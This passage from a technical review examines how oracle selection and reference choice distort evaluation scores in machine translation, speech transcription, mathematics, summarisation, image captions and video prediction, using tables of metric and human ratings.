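The version that human raters later scored avoided these errors, but its references scored lower where the selector had kept a candidate from an open model. Kanojia and colleagues compared their references with six of the strongest systems on the same passages, using human ratings from 0 to 100. Where the selector had kept a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the references averaged 81.4, within about two points of all six systems. Where it had kept one from an open model (most of these models specialise in translation), they averaged 65.2, 14 to 17 points behind the six systems. For spoken documents, the gap was about 24 points.

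Gemini's own competition entry scored 82.8 on the first group of passages and 82.5 on the second, so the second group wasn't harder to translate. The selector had often passed over a better candidate because MetricX, the metric it mainly relied on, overrated two of the specialised models.

#### Scores on the documents a model won

Judging MetricX from the selected documents alone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. The table gives MetricX's average error score for each model, where lower is better, and the human rating of the documents each model won.

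| Model | MetricX, all candidates | MetricX, documents won | Human rating, documents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 3.29 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 5.12 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 4.98 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 2.60 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 3.26 | 63.9 |
| Aya-Expanse | 12.53 | 4.56 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 3.53 | 62.6 |

A model wins a document only when its MetricX score is good compared with the others', so its average over the documents it won leaves out its failures. EuroLLM averages 13.03 over all its candidates and 3.53 over the 35 documents it won. The averages also cover different documents, some much harder than others. For both reasons, they are not good evidence that MetricX ranks the models almost backwards, as it appears to on the documents won. There, HY-MT1.5 has the best score and the lowest human rating, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini have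 the worst scores and the highest ratings.

Over all candidates, the rank correlation between MetricX and the human ratings is close to zero. MetricX scores were almost useless for predicting which models people would prefer, but they didn't systematically rank the worse models higher. This comparison is imperfect because the human ratings still cover only the documents that each model won.

#### Favouring a contributor

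GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the references. When Kanojia and colleagues scored the competing systems against these references with chrF, GPT-5.5 came first with 64.0, but human raters placed it eighth. Some of the references had its style and word choices, which gave it an advantage over equally good systems.

The new references still ranked most systems well. On the passages that also had a human translation, the correlation with the human ranking of 30 systems was 0.83 using the new references and 0.82 using the human translations. The researchers tested this only with chrF and only for the six language pairs with human translations. A set of references can therefore rank systems well enough overall and still misplace a system that contributed to it.

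A human reference would probably have prevented the wrong-language winners, since a Russian text has little in common with a Kazakh reference. But oracle winners have their own weakness as references, because each tends to resemble the human translation used to select it. Using them as the second reference in a swap test would make the transfer ratio far too high.

### Other tasks

The reference-specific part of a score should be small when competent people would all produce the same output, and large when they wouldn't. Chitale and colleagues measured how much references vary in several tasks. They converted all the references for one input into vectors that represent their meaning, calculated how widely the vectors spread, and divided this by the spread of references drawn at random from the whole dataset. A value of 0 means the references for an input all have the same meaning, and 1 means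 they differ as much as references for unrelated inputs.

| Task | Spread of references |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.15 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.35 |
| Peer review | 0.61 |
| Image captions | 0.62 |
| Stories | 0.90 |
| Dialogue | 0.92 |

The transfer ratio depends on how much the references differ compared with how much the candidates differ in quality, so it can't be read directly from these values. Translation has the lowest spread, yet over 40% of the English–German oracle's gain disappeared when the other reference selected the winners. The candidates for one sentence also mean nearly the same thing, so small differences in wording can decide which one wins.

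#### Speech and mathematics

A recording can have more than one correct transcript, because transcribers have to decide whether to write down every "um" and repeated word. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) collected several professional transcripts of the same interviews and found that they can differ substantially. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on error rates. It used two human transcripts of 16 hours of podcasts, one word for word and the other lightly edited, and scored a commercial system in two matching styles.

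| System output | Errors against word-for-word transcript | Errors against edited transcript | Errors where both transcripts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 8.03% | 12.33% | 4.35% |
| Edited | 12.47% | 7.06% | 4.29% |

Each version scores far better against a reference in its own style, but the two are about equally accurate on the words that both transcribers wrote. Automatic clean-up rules removed only part of the difference. For another system, these rules reduced the error rate against the word-for-word transcript from 11.21% to 9.23%, while accepting either transcript's version of each passage reduced it to 5.45%.

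An oracle that picks among many transcripts may score better partly because its pick keeps or drops the same "um"s as the transcriber. We expect the reference-specific part of the gain to be small only if all transcribers follow the same style guide. No one seems to have checked this with a swap test on speech.

In mathematics, a program that checks only the final number should give the same result whoever wrote the reference solution, so the reference-specific part should be close to zero. Metric error can still remain, and changing the reference would not reveal it when the final answer is correct but the reasoning is faulty. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions by comparing automatic marking with manual checks, and the gap between automatic and manual accuracy persisted as the number of candidates grew. Keeping the reference-specific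 part small also depends on using a proper answer checker. When Chang and colleagues used BLEU on mathematics, it agreed poorly with reward models, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways.

#### Summaries and captions

Summarisers have to decide what to include as well as how to word it. *References Matter* took news articles with 11 human summaries each and scored every summary against the others with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The best- and worst-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 points apart on average, while the range across all the automatic systems was less than 20 points. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because they use different sets of references, but they suggest that much of a word-matching oracle's gain on summaries would come from the choice of reference.

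For captions, the reference-specific part is probably large, because captions of the same photo differ so much (the spread in the table is 0.62). One person may describe the dog and another the beach, and an oracle will favour whichever the reference mentions. This is an inference from the spread, as the study didn't select candidates with one caption and score them with another.

#### Predicted video

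In video prediction, a model takes the first few frames and generates what might happen next. A ball could bounce left or right, but the recording shows only one outcome. As *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) explains, the usual metrics penalise every prediction that differs from the recording, however plausible.

An oracle score can be used to check whether a model's range of predictions includes the true future. *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017) does this by generating 100 possible futures and reporting the one closest to the real recording, and *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* (2020) describes this as the common approach. This use of an oracle is sound if every model gets the same number of attempts, because it measures what the pool of predictions contains.

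The score is much less informative about how good a typical prediction looks. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018) had people choose between videos and found that the models they preferred generally did not have the best scores on standard metrics.

The inflation is also harder to measure here than in translation, where a researcher can pay for a second reference. The swap test is impossible for ordinary footage because nobody can record a second version of what happened next. In a simulator, researchers could restart the scene with different random events to obtain another true future.
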